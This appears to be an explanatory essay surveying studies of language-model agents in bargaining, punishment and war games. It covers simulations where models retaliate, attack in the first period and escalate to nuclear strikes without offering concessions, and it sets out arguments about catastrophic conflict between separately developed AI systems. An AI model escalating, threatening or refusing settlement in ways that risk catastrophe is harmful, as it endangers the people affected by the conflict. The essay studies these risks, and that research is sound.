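Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated the sixteen-city game with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. The correlation between the fines an agent received in one round and those it imposed in the next was close to zero for every size, between −0.13 and 0.12. This doesn't show whether agents would retaliate if they knew they had been fined, because the prompt that asked them whom to fine listed only that round's contributions, not the fines they had received. Some of the models fined high contributors in the first round, before anyone had fined them, so those fines could not have been revenge.

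Models will pay to punish unfairness in games that allow it. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) had models watch an unfair division and decide whether to penalise it at their own expense. GPT models punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate almost regardless of the cost, while Qwen-2.5 seldom punished at all. The harm came from a fairness standard rather than a hostile scenario, and the models applied that standard differently. A market with agents like these could contain some that punish low offers and others that don't account for punishment. But the models acted only as onlookers, so the results don't show how they would respond to being punished.

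According to the survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), language models generally play tit-for-tat in repeated games. They rarely betray a partner first, but they retaliate if betrayed. This can prolong a conflict, but it also gives the other side a way to end it by cooperating again.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a small example in which two agents repeatedly chose amounts. One agent's marginal profit was 15 − 2*x₁* − *x₂*, where *x₁* was its own amount and *x₂* was its opponent's. The agent had been cooperating at 3.75 when the researchers made its opponent jump to 5.625. The agent responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most. When the opponent then dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

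The paper calls this retaliation, and the agent did give up a little profit. However, 5 is also the amount that two self-interested players would each choose in equilibrium, since 15 − 3 × 5 = 0. The agent may have been returning to ordinary competition rather than trying to hurt its opponent, and in either case the conflict lasted one round.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes a Mixtral agent that decided against imposing a fine because it might "initiate a cycle of retaliation". A single quotation doesn't show how common such restraint is.

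### Rising demands and rare threats

None of these games involves a failed bargain. The closest recent experiment is in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). Two copies of Google's Gemma3-12B divided road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. Each claimed a share in up to five rounds, and they had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Aggressive agents were instructed to get as much road as possible, and fair agents to consider both groups' needs. The table covers 1,080 negotiations, 270 for each combination.

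| Agents with fair instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 31% |
| Human drivers' agent only | 63% |
| Self-driving cars' agent only | 85% |
| Both | 99.6% |

Zhou and colleagues report "conflict escalation" in all 330 failed negotiations and in only 20 of the 750 successful ones. They use the term for cases where one agent pressured or dismissed the other, and the other then raised its claim. That makes a deal harder to reach, but it differs from accepting a loss to make the other side worse off. The agents had no way to harm each other. When they failed to agree, a fixed rule divided the road in proportion to traffic, and they lost only about a third of its value through delay.

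The failures also came mostly from the instruction to be aggressive. Pairs with different instructions agreed 74% of the time on average, compared with 65% for pairs with matching instructions, so the mismatch did not add to the failures.

Agents in Yao and colleagues' resource game could have hurt each other by deliberately ordering too much, but they rarely even hinted at it. An AI judge found threatening language in 2.4% of 2,880 rounds, compared with appeals to fairness in 17.4%. After a round in which the agents over-ordered, they usually tried again to reach a deal. They almost never repeated the same orders, and they earned something in 83.3% of the following rounds.

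### War games

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini agents played a simulated conflict lasting up to ten periods. In each period, they chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking an opponent who did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

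War broke out in 65% of games with two agents and 81.3% with three. Letting two agents send messages reduced the rate to 42.5%. Every game ended in war when the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods. In the basic version, almost all wars began in the first period, before the agents had any harm to retaliate for or any offer to reject. The payoffs made restraint dangerous, which explains these attacks without any conflict over fairness.

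In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, but they never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

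Much of this also came from the scenario. Payne had the models play leaders in a crisis, with threats and weapons available, and did not give them different fairness principles. Deadlines especially affected GPT-5.2. On a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war, the median of its most extreme actions rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. But the models also differed in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

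Small changes in a prompt may affect the results as much as the larger design does. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing for this, for example by changing the persona, instructions or memory format while keeping a game's payoffs fixed. Until researchers run such tests on the war games, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The results still show that current models will escalate when a scenario gives them the means and a strong reason.

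### The case for coordinating beforehand

In more dangerous disputes, refusing an offer can amount to escalation. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case outcomes of AI, describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems bargain over territory. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and war follows if the other refuses. Because the disagreement point is war, a responder with a different idea of an acceptable offer could cause a catastrophe merely by refusing.

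The essay argues that alignment, which means making a system do what its developers want, would not remove this danger. Its analogy is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when both governments nearly caused a nuclear war that they would have considered a moral catastrophe. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help either. Two very capable systems may still prefer different agreements, and rationality alone does not determine which they should choose. They may also start with different beliefs about each other, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

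A system might refuse an offer even when it correctly predicts that war will follow, because a system that accepts every offer can be exploited. It could have learned to refuse from human examples or from competition during training. Its developer could also have committed it to refuse before a rival's system made a similar commitment.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, developing AI systems separately makes all this more likely, because systems learn to get along with the partners they meet in training. The Center cites the ultimatum games in fifteen societies as an analogy. It also cites a review by Matsumoto and Hwang (2011), which found that most studies of games between cultures show less cooperation and more competition than games within one culture. The Center considers this weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could produce the same result. In Yao and colleagues' experiment,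 models from different companies did better together than with their own copies, which also counts against a general rule that separately developed systems do worse together.

If the systems tried to settle their differences by choosing a common procedure, they would face another bargaining problem, because every procedure favours somebody. The essay describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". It argues that developers should coordinate before they release their systems. At that stage, developers know less about which arrangement will favour them, so avoiding conflict should matter more to them than winning a slightly larger share. They could agree on compatible features, such as a shared rule for dividing gains and punishing violations, or they could build one system together.

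### Replies

One reply is that fighting destroys value, so both sides can do better by agreeing. Suppose systems A and B dispute territory worth 100. Both know that A would win a war 60% of the time and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. The width of this range, 20, equals their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more divisions that both prefer to fighting.

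The textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society lists the usual reasons why rational parties fight instead of settling. One is private information. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. If A believes it would win 80% of the time and B believes it would win 60% of the time, A wants at least 70 and B wants at least 50, so no split satisfies both. Both also have reasons to exaggerate their strength.

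Another reason is that they may be unable to keep a promise. Suppose A and B agree to draw lots instead of fighting, with a 60% chance for A. If A attacks whenever it loses the draw, it ends up with the territory 84% of the time. B has no reason to accept unless something binds A to the result. A coming shift in power creates a similar problem, because the side about to weaken may prefer to attack first. The textbook also mentions prizes that the parties cannot divide, although a binding lottery or a side payment could often solve that problem.

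Capable AI systems might handle these problems better than governments do. They could let each other inspect their forecasts or code, and might build agreements that neither side could break. But they may also become better at deception, and a system that reveals its military plans becomes easier to attack. Better communication and enforcement would therefore reduce the danger but might not remove it.

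A conflict over fairness can persist even with perfect information and binding contracts. If A insists on 65 units because it developed the territory, and B insists on 45 because it has more people, their claims add up to 110 units when only 100 are available. Any agreement requires at least one side to take less than it considers fair. A division of 60 and 40 would leave each side 10 units better off than war, but neither will accept it because each would get 5 units less than it claims.

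That willingness need not make a system easy to exploit. Under Yudkowsky's rule of refusing some of the time, a responder who considers 60 out of 100 fair refuses an offer of 50 about 20% of the time. If refusal causes a war in which the proposer loses 1,000, refusing about 1% of the time is enough to make the low offer unprofitable. The lower refusal rate greatly reduces the risk of war, but a 1% chance of catastrophe is still large, especially if the dispute recurs.

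Another proposal is to make threats less harmful when carried out. A surrogate goal is something an agent treats as important even though its user does not care about it. For example, a seller's agent could bargain as if losing a worthless token were as bad as losing money. A blackmailer could then threaten the token instead of the money, and carrying out the threat would not harm the seller. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with test cases such as an airport negotiating landing fees with an airline. The agent has to take threats to the token as seriously as threats to the money, or the blackmailer will go back to threatening the money.

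Choosing a procedure may also be less difficult than an endless regress suggests, because systems could agree on an arbitrator or a coin toss before a dispute arises, when neither knows whom it will favour. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes the same advantage to developers. An early agreement would not help systems whose makers had already committed them to incompatible rules.

Developers might also fix the problem without a formal agreement. If early systems clash when little is at stake, companies can adjust them until they cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this possibility but thinks it depends on how quickly and smoothly AI advances. A company that goes straight from harmless shopping agents to very powerful systems would have little chance to learn from small failures.

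Coordination between developers is itself a bargaining problem, because each may want the standard that suits its own system. If one company is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to what it has released. In a close race, companies may settle on incompatible designs before they see what their rivals have done. The essay suggests tournaments in which different developers' systems meet before release, and rules that require companies to test new systems against existing ones. Such rules would encourage compatibility but also let whichever company releases first set the terms for everyone else, which could make the race worse.
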